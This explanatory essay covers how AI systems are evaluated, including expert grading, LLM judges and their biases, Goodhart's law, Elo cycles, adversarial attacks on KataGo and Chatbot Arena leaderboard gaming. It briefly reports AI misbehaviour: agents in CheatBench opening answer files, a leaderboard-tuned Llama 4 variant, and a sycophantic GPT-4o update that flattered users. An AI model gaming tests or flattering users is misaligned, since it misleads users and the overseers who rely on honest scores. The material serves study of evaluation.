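GDPval is a benchmark of professional tasks, such as producing a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025). The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025).

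For 220 of these tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. These comparisons didn't require an absolute standard for a good legal brief, just as a rating list can be calculated from game results alone. Each model did every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The best of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons.

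Patwardhan and colleagues also measured how often two experts agreed on the same piece of work. They scored a preference for the model as 1, a preference for the human as 0 and a tie as one half, and defined agreement as one minus the difference between the two experts' scores. Average agreement was 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected if the experts had tossed coins. In a separate exercise, other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human's. In 23% of their ratings, they said the model's work was better.

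The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert with strong views about AI could have let these clues influence their judgement. Favouritism towards OpenAI is less likely to have affected the main result, since a competitor's model came first.

Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each expert independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². An error rate of about 18% would produce the agreement rate OpenAI measured. This is a rough estimate, because some disagreements must be about taste, where neither expert is wrong.

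### What random errors cost

Suppose a system truly succeeds on a fraction q of its tasks, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on a fraction e, whether the work is good or bad. The judge passes the good work it recognises and the bad work it mistakes for good:

observed success rate = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q

At e = 0.2, a system that succeeds on 50% of its tasks appears to succeed on 50%, and one that succeeds on 55% appears to succeed on 53%, so the true gap of 5 points shrinks to 3. An evaluator who knows e can reverse the formula to recover the true rates, but this also magnifies the chance variation in the results, so it doesn't make the comparison more certain.

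Chance variation falls with the square root of the number of trials, so detecting a gap 0.6 times as large takes about 2.8 times as many trials (1/0.6²). A 5-point gap between two systems near 50% reaches two standard errors after about 800 tasks each with a perfect judge, and about 2,200 each with a judge who errs a fifth of the time.

| Judge's error rate | Observed gap when the true gap is 5 points | Trials needed, relative to a perfect judge |
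|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 3 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 2 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 1 | 25 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

These multipliers are for success rates near 50%. When the success rate is around 80%, an error rate of 20% means about 3.8 times as many trials are needed. The multiplier is larger there because errors pull the observed rate towards 50%, where results vary most.

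Taking a majority vote of three such judges reduces the error rate from 20% to about 10%, provided they make their mistakes independently. The evaluator then needs 1.6 times as many tasks as with a perfect judge, instead of the 2.8 times needed with one judge per task. But each task now needs three verdicts, so the total number of verdicts rises from 2.8 to 4.8 times what a perfect judge would need. The extra judges are worth paying for if the tasks are expensive, but if most of the cost is in the grading, it makes more sense to grade more tasks once each.

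### EuroExec

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) shows how well this averaging can work. Forty-seven experts wrote 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, based on cases from their own careers. The questions require local knowledge, such as knowing to consult the works council in a German personnel decision. Six models answered every question, and their answers averaged about 7,500 words.

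Two experts independently graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as reasoning and actionability, and checked it against a list of 5 to 10 requirements that the question's author had written. They also ranked the answers by preference. An answer counted as solving the question if its average score was at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the requirements. The grading took more than 4,000 hours.

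For 33 of the questions, the authors also wrote an ideal answer, which two other experts graded blind. Sovrano AI, the company behind the study, then had DeepSeek V4 Pro grade the models' answers to all the questions in the same way.

| Answers by | Solved | Score from experts | Score from DeepSeek | Checklist, experts | Checklist, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (33 questions) | 92.4% | 4.33 | – | 94.9% | – |
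| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The experts disagreed a lot about individual answers. Arnal and colleagues report agreement as Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.34 for the experts' preferences, so two experts agreed about which of two answers was better roughly 67% of the time. For the checklist it was 0.43, or about 71%. Specific requirements evidently reduced the influence of personal taste, but it still mattered quite a lot.

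Despite this, the ranking of the models was very stable. About 150 questions were enough to separate each model from the next with high statistical significance. The rankings from the ten harshest experts and the ten most lenient differed only in the order of the top two models.

The comparison with human experts is less convincing. The person who wrote the ideal answer also wrote the question and its checklist, so the answer met 95% of the requirements, as one would expect. The writers also had to keep rewriting each question until the model Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the checklist on average, which took about thirty attempts per question. The human answers went through no such filter. The experts may well be better than the models at these decisions, but their advantage is probably smaller than the gap between 92.4% and 56.9%.

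### Errors that don't average out

Random errors shrink the gap between two systems, but they don't put the wrong system ahead in the long run. A systematic error can. Let f be the share of bad work that a judge passes, and m the share of good work that it fails. The judge's bias is the observed success rate minus the true one:

bias = f(1 − q) − mq

Suppose two systems both truly succeed half the time, and the judge rejects 10% of the good work from each. The judge likes the first system's style and accepts 30% of its bad work, compared with 10% of the second's. The first system then appears to succeed 60% of the time and the second 50%. These error rates don't depend on the number of trials, so after a million trials the evaluator will be extremely confident of a 10-point difference that doesn't exist. Adding more judges doesn't help if they all like the same style.

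Evaluators use LLM judges, large language models that grade another system's output, because the alternatives are limited. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out that writing a program to score open-ended answers by fixed rules is extremely hard. Measuring how closely the wording matches a reference answer doesn't work well, and human grading is slow and costly, especially when developers want scores continuously during training. An LLM judge can compare two answers or score a single one. Comparison is better at catching small differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems.

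Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, list several biases found in LLM judges. These judges rate their own outputs above those of other models. They also rate longer answers and answers with lists higher, regardless of quality, and the order of the options affects their choice. An evaluator can correct for a known bias, for instance by showing each pair in both orders, but is unlikely to find every bias. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys newer judges that carry out explicit checks before giving a verdict.

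OpenAI trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, for GDPval. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, only about 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But it followed the experts less closely when it graded OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with models' tendency to favour their own answers, and don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

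OpenAI now also uses an internal follow-up called GDPval v2. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on this benchmark, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A grading bias of a few points could create or hide much of such a gain, and outsiders can't easily check an internal benchmark.

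In EuroExec, DeepSeek ranked the six models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the differences. The best and worst models were 1.1 points apart in the experts' scores and 1.8 in DeepSeek's. On the checklist, Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 3.5 percentage points in the experts' grading and by 9.9 in DeepSeek's. Using DeepSeek alone would have produced the same ranking and saved thousands of hours, but the experts' scores were needed to establish that.

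DeepSeek's rankings matched those of individual experts more closely than the experts' rankings matched each other. Arnal and colleagues regard this as an artefact of DeepSeek's exaggerated scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. But a judge that put the generally stronger models first on nearly every question would also do well on this measure, even if it often missed cases where a weaker model gave the better answer.

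A judge's errors can only be measured against something more reliable, which is often scarce. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests an LLM judge on the quality of code in 54 directories. Human experts scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated to those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model.

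### A judge no better than the system it judges

Bias becomes especially troublesome when the system is better than its judge. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and wrong on the other 20. One model is right on the same 80 and on 5 more. On the remaining 15, the model is wrong and so gives the same answer as the judge, who marks 95 of its answers as correct. A better model, right on the same 80 and on 15 more, scores only 85, and a perfect model scores 80. The judge ranks the models in reverse order because every improvement is on a question that the judge gets wrong.

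Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when the models correctly answer every question the judge does. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B, which correctly answers 79% of the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark, to judge ten leading models, the ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed.

High agreement between the judge and the ground truth doesn't rule this out. If a judge agrees with the truth on a fraction r of a model's answers, its bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction, so two models must differ by more than 2(1 − r) before the evaluator can be sure which is better. At 85% agreement, that is 30 percentage points. Ranking models 2 points apart with certainty would require agreement above 99%. This is the worst case, and most judges will do better, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show which ones.

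The obvious remedy is to have experts grade a small sample and use it to correct the judge. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the evaluator computes

estimate = average judge verdict on a large set + average of (expert verdict − judge verdict) on a small set

Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. On another 200, the experts pass 62% and the judge passes 68%. The judge's pass rate on those 200 is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 64%. The correction is right on average whatever the judge's biases are, but it relies on only 200 answers, so grading another million with the judge wouldn't make it more precise.

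An evaluator can also combine this estimate with the plain average of the expert verdicts, choosing the weights so that the result is never less precise than using the experts alone. Dorner and colleagues show that, for pass-or-fail verdicts on randomly chosen tasks, no other unbiased method is more precise. (An unbiased method is one that gives the right answer on average.) They measure the benefit as the factor by which the judge effectively multiplies the number of expert labels:

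factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Their main theorem assumes that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its task. In that case ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most 2. With 500 expert labels and unlimited verdicts from such a judge, an evaluator can do no better than with 1,000 expert labels and no judge.

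A model that succeeds 90% of the time illustrates why the judge helps so little. If the judge is also right 90% of the time, it makes as many mistakes as the model does. It could reach that accuracy by passing every answer, which would give the evaluator no information. If it instead errs at random on 10% of both good and bad answers, ρ² is about 0.39 and the factor is 1.6.

The savings grow as the judge becomes more accurate than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, the factor for pass-or-fail verdicts stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

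The bound doesn't apply when checking work is much easier than doing it, since a judge can then be more accurate than the system it judges. A chess referee is the extreme case. The bound also doesn't apply when there is enough data to train a specialised judge that outperforms the model, or when a strong model judges a weaker one. Dividing the tasks into groups and sampling each separately may help a little, although in the paper's tests the gain rarely exceeded a factor of 2 either. The theorem also applies to human judges, so labels from poorly instructed crowdworkers are of little use if the workers are less accurate than the model.

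### Modelling the judge's mistakes

The theorem covers only unbiased methods, so an evaluator might do better by accepting a small bias in return for less random variation. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, do this by estimating how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Their starting point is a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

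true failure rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

A judge's detection rate is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good answers it flags. If the judge flags 30% of answers, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the true failure rate is (30 − 10)/(80 − 10), or about 29%. If the detection rate is instead 70%, the true failure rate is about 33%. An evaluator with only twenty expert-confirmed failures can't reliably tell these two detection rates apart.

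Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate together with the judge's detection and false-alarm rates, choosing the values that best fit both the experts' labels and the judge's verdicts. They restrict each of the judge's two rates to a plausible range calculated from the expert-labelled answers. If the judge caught 16 of 20 known failures, for example, its detection rate is restricted to between roughly 67% and 87%. This prevents absurd estimates when labels are scarce. However, the range has only a 75% chance of containing the true rate, and when it doesn't, the restriction biases the estimate.

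This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, as it is for a simple average, a 30% reduction has the same effect as collecting about 43% more labels. This helps when each label takes an expert an hour, but the evaluator still needs most of the labels.

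The experts and the judge must also grade answers from the same model, so each new model needs new expert labels. Like the theorem, the method treats those labels as correct. But in professional work, two experts agree about 70% of the time, so the labels used to correct the judge contain many errors.

### Results that arrive late or never

AlphaZero's early sacrifices might have looked like blunders to an expert grading them one by one, but the result of the game, a few hours later, showed that they had worked. An AI system's unusual business plan might also look like a mistake to an expert, but it would take years to find out whether the plan makes money. By then, the system's developer will probably have replaced it several times.

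Some open-ended work never gets a decisive outcome. The real test of a memo about whether a contract is enforceable is a court ruling, and most contracts never go to court. A company that chooses one business plan doesn't find out how the others would have done, and even the chosen plan may succeed because a competitor went bankrupt. A single game of chess is also weak evidence, but engines can play again from the same position, while a company can't relaunch under the same conditions.

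Evaluators therefore usually grade the document instead of its consequences. EuroExec takes its questions from real cases, but its checklists contain what each question's author thought a good answer must include. In GDPval, an expert compares two finished pieces of work that nobody has used. This makes grading possible within hours, but it can miss the errors that matter most. When experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost these comparisons, they called about 3% of it catastrophic, for example because it contained a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. The main score counts each of these as one loss, the same as a report that was slightly less detailed than the human's.

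### Two research papers and their original authors

The value of a research paper may take years to become clear, so conferences rely on reviewers to predict it. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. The second figure follows from the first if a conference accepts about a quarter of its submissions.

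This makes conference acceptance weak evidence that an AI system can do research. AI systems can also produce papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only those accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues tried a different approach, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use for the research, GPUs for experiments and web access. The researchers' findings weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

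They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small, unconvincing tests. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called a "huge leap". Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, had similar problems.

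The authors had spent months on the same questions, so they were better placed than almost anyone else to judge the answers. But they knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the agent's. Two papers are also a very small sample. These are reasons to be careful with a borderline score, but they are unlikely to explain two clear rejections, and the written criticisms are specific enough for other experts to check. The method would be less reliable if an agent found a better approach than the authors had, because their own work might make them slow to recognize it.

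The agents could also consult AI reviewers. One was a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human authors, though it mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight.

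Kirgis and colleagues point out that their experiment can't establish that the stricter AI reviewer could replace the experts, even though it reached the same verdict. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have looked just as accurate.

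## Winning as an objective and scores as proxies

Even if every reviewer agreed on a paper's score, the score could become a poor guide to quality once developers trained their systems to raise it. A review score is a proxy, something measured in place of what one wants, and a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. This is known as Goodhart's law.

In 1975, while writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart noted that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once someone tries to use it for control. Most people know Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of French-colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats, which could then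 breed more rats.

### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can operate when someone selects for high values of a measure, M, as a proxy for a goal, G.

In the regressional variant, M is G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for high noise. Suppose a test score is the sum of ability and luck, and both vary equally among the candidates. People who score 30 points above the mean will then be, on average, only 15 points above the mean in ability. The top scorer is still the best choice, but the score overstates their ability. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure avoids this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this variant with the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and treats it as the easiest to deal with, since anyone who knows how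 noisy the measure is can discount the score accordingly.

The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because selection leads to cases unlike any in which people observed the relationship between M and G. Height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. A team could not have predicted this from data on ordinary players.

The causal variant occurs when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, and so breaks its link with the goal. A teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering them, without teaching the pupils anything. Coaching pupils in exam technique may do some good, but their marks then become a less reliable measure of what they know.

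In the adversarial variant, someone else with different aims exploits the measure, as the rat catchers did. The agents in CheatBench that opened answer files did much the same.

How much harm optimizing a proxy does depends on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is merely useless, and strong when it damages the goal. They prove that the difference depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large, which is the tail of the gap's distribution. If very large gaps are fairly common, the highest-scoring option probably has an enormous error.

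### A goal that is its own measure

In a chess match, the measure and the goal are the same. The player's goal is to win under the rules, and the referee records whether the player has done so. An engine that optimises the result harder can therefore only win more often.

Chess has proxies for winning, such as the number of pieces a player has left. A program trained only to capture pieces would take a rook even if that allowed checkmate. In Go, the obvious proxy is the margin of victory. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty, although the larger margin looks more impressive.

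DeepMind's AlphaGo maximised its estimated chance of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a move with a 95% chance of winning by half a point over one with a 90% chance of winning by 20 points. When it was ahead, it gave up points for safety, and some of these moves looked like mistakes to human commentators. A program trained to maximise its margin would have taken more risks and lost some games that AlphaGo won.

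In chess and Go, winning is the goal itself, but a rating is an inexact proxy for how well a player would do against any opponent. It is calculated only from games against opponents the player has actually met.

### Rock-paper-scissors

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how badly Elo ratings can predict results, using an example with three players: one always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Each player always beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three score 50% overall and get the same Elo rating. The ratings predict an even match for every pair, even though the same player in each pair wins every time.

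They also give the exact condition under which Elo ratings can reproduce a set of winning probabilities. If p is the probability of winning, the odds are p/(1 − p). For every three players i, j and k,

(odds that i beats j) × (odds that j beats k) × (odds that k beats i) = 1

Suppose A beats B two-thirds of the time and B beats C two-thirds of the time, so both odds are 2. For ratings to describe all three players correctly, the odds of C beating A must be 1/4, so A must beat C in 80% of their games. If C instead beat A two-thirds of the time, the product of the three odds would be 8 rather than the required 1, and no set of ratings could fit the results.

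This happens with real Go programs. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to published results for seven versions of AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. Two of the AlphaGo versions formed a cycle with Zen. One of these versions relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other on a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Pairing | Actual score of the first program | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers per player |
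|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Value version against Zen | 40% | 58% | 46% |

Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from an extended system in which each player has a rating r and two further numbers, a and b. In place of the rating difference, it uses

rᵢ − rⱼ + aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

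If the rock, paper and scissors players have equal ratings and their pairs (a, b) are equally spaced around a circle, the extra terms favour the right player in every match. However, a single number no longer ranks the players.

Cycles also make a rating depend on who else is on the list. If someone enters ten copies of the scissors player, rock's rating rises although rock hasn't changed. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore propose weighting the opponents so that extra copies make no difference.

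How much this matters for engines depends on where the cycles occur. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares a game to a spinning top whose height is overall skill and whose width is the amount of cycling. The top is widest among mediocre players, whose styles may counter each other. It narrows towards the strongest players, where skill mostly decides the result, and towards the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything.

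Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the wide part can be enormous. Two Go programs could use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, then play to a result arranged in advance for that pair. Half the board has room for at least 1,000 bits of this code, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. They acknowledge that no sensible player would use these strategies. The narrowing at the top is a hypothesis, which they support with experiments on nine games. If it holds, ratings should work best for the strongest engines.

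### Attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tried to find a player that could beat KataGo without being good at Go. They chose KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their program, the adversary, entirely in games against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its internal weights. To keep the adversary from losing every game, they first matched it against early versions of KataGo, moved on to stronger ones as it improved, and then let KataGo search more deeply.

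The first adversary exploited the area scoring that engines use, which gives a player no credit for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones could not avoid capture. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if the game were settled, and the adversary then passed too, ending the game while it was ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

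Two human players would probably have agreed that the stray stones were dead and given KataGo the games, but it did lose them under the rules it had trained on. So even a win can be a proxy if the programmed rules differ slightly from the game someone had in mind.

The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The first adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against the repaired KataGo, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won in a completely different way.

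| Positions KataGo searched per move | Passing fix | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helped but didn't solve the problem, although the last figure is based on fifty games and is uncertain by more than ten points either way.

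The second adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside and captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

This adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, but human amateurs beat the adversary. By the Elo formula, a 97.3% score against KataGo would put the adversary more than 600 points above it, so a rating list of only those two would rank a player that loses to amateurs above one that beats professionals.

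One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would hardly ever lose.

The win condition worked throughout. The adversary captured the stones and finished with more points, and no expert had to confirm that. KataGo's rating still predicted its results well against ordinary opponents, but it was not a reliable guide to its skill against opponents unlike those it had met. Players had used KataGo heavily since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the weakness.

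One could reconcile the spinning-top account with this by saying that KataGo was never near the top, because a player there would have no such weakness. But KataGo's rating didn't reveal that, so the account doesn't much help someone decide how far to trust the rating.

### Defending KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the engine's practice games from positions with the ring attack under way. The existing adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of 400 games against an updated KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

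In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence, which the developer had since extended, and tested two others. For one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

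| Defence | New attack | Positions searched by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions (December 2023) | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions (May 2024) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring with a very small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring built while leaving many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
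| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers received different amounts of training and the defenders searched to different depths. The attacker that won 81% of its games when the defender searched 512 positions won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096. The nine-round defence lost only a few per cent of its games against the attacks it had trained on.

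Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People can easily explain to a novice how to defend against it, yet the program didn't generalise from thousands of examples to a ring of a slightly different shape. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the convolutional network as the cause and suspect training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with its own blind spots. They think training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually produce a successful defence, since defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute.

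The experiments give evaluators a reason to look for opponents that do unusually well against a particular engine, as well as opponents that are strong in general. This search is practical in Go because every game ends in a clear result. A developer testing a chatbot this way would first need to decide whether an odd answer counts as a failure.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called LMArena, rates AI models on open-ended conversation the way chess federations rate players, from head-to-head results. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site fits the Bradley–Terry statistical model to the votes and publishes the ratings.

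In chess, this calculation uses wins and losses, but on the Arena it uses the opinions of visitors, who may not know whether an answer is correct. The Arena rating is therefore a proxy for quality even if nobody tries to game it. The data company Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It has a commercial interest in finding fault with free votes, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but people who don't check answers probably prefer a convincing wrong one fairly often.

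*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the Arena using records of two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits models to the Arena and believed that the site was showing one of its models too rarely. The audit found that companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. According to the conference abstract, one provider that tested 27 variants then published a model that ranked second.

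Choosing the highest of several noisy ratings is an example of regressional Goodhart. To demonstrate it, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the first two ratings don't differ meaningfully because their error margins, about 20 points each way, overlap. That is true, but a company that publishes only the higher rating still benefits from the noise.

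The two sides disagree about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation, but their paper gives inconsistent gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending the Arena, attributes the larger figures to an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ.

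A rough calculation supports LMArena on this point. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance typically moves a rating by about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high, and more votes would gradually shrink that error. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences between the variants.

A real difference in Arena rating isn't necessarily a difference in quality. Suppose a company tests 27 variants whose true Arena ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest measured rating will be about 23 points above the average variant. About 6 of those points are due to luck and will disappear with fresh votes. The other 17 will remain because voters prefer that variant, perhaps for its accuracy or its cheerful tone. LMArena argues that a benchmark should help companies find their best models, but this supports using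 Arena ratings only if the variant voters prefer is also the best model.

Surge AI believes Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick specifically for the leaderboard. When asked what time it was, this version produced bulleted options, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena conversations raises scores. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena. The researchers also tested the copies on the MMLU exam questions.

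| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The ArenaHard win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. This is a controlled example of a score rising without any sign of broader improvement, but the answers may still have been better. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a model could become a more helpful writer without doing better on it. LMArena also points out that ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers, so the experiment didn't measure ratings from human voters.

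Unlike the rules of chess, the Arena's questions also change over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, so their ratings depended on older prompts. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues found that the final ranking was different if they removed one model before the mix of tasks changed.

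LMArena denies favouring large companies and says its testing policy has been public since March 2024. The programmer Simon Willison thought its first replies avoided the question of companies publishing only their best result. LMArena later promised that if a company tests more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's rating will be marked as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes. This should remove most of the effect of luck, but fresh votes can't correct for voters' preferences.

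### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, a similar preference for pleasing answers affected ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, over 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced their anger and doubts. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

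OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. It scores each answer using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

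Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those for mathematics, coding and general usefulness, mostly looked good. The company also gave the model to a small group of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the existing version. The users seemed to like the update.

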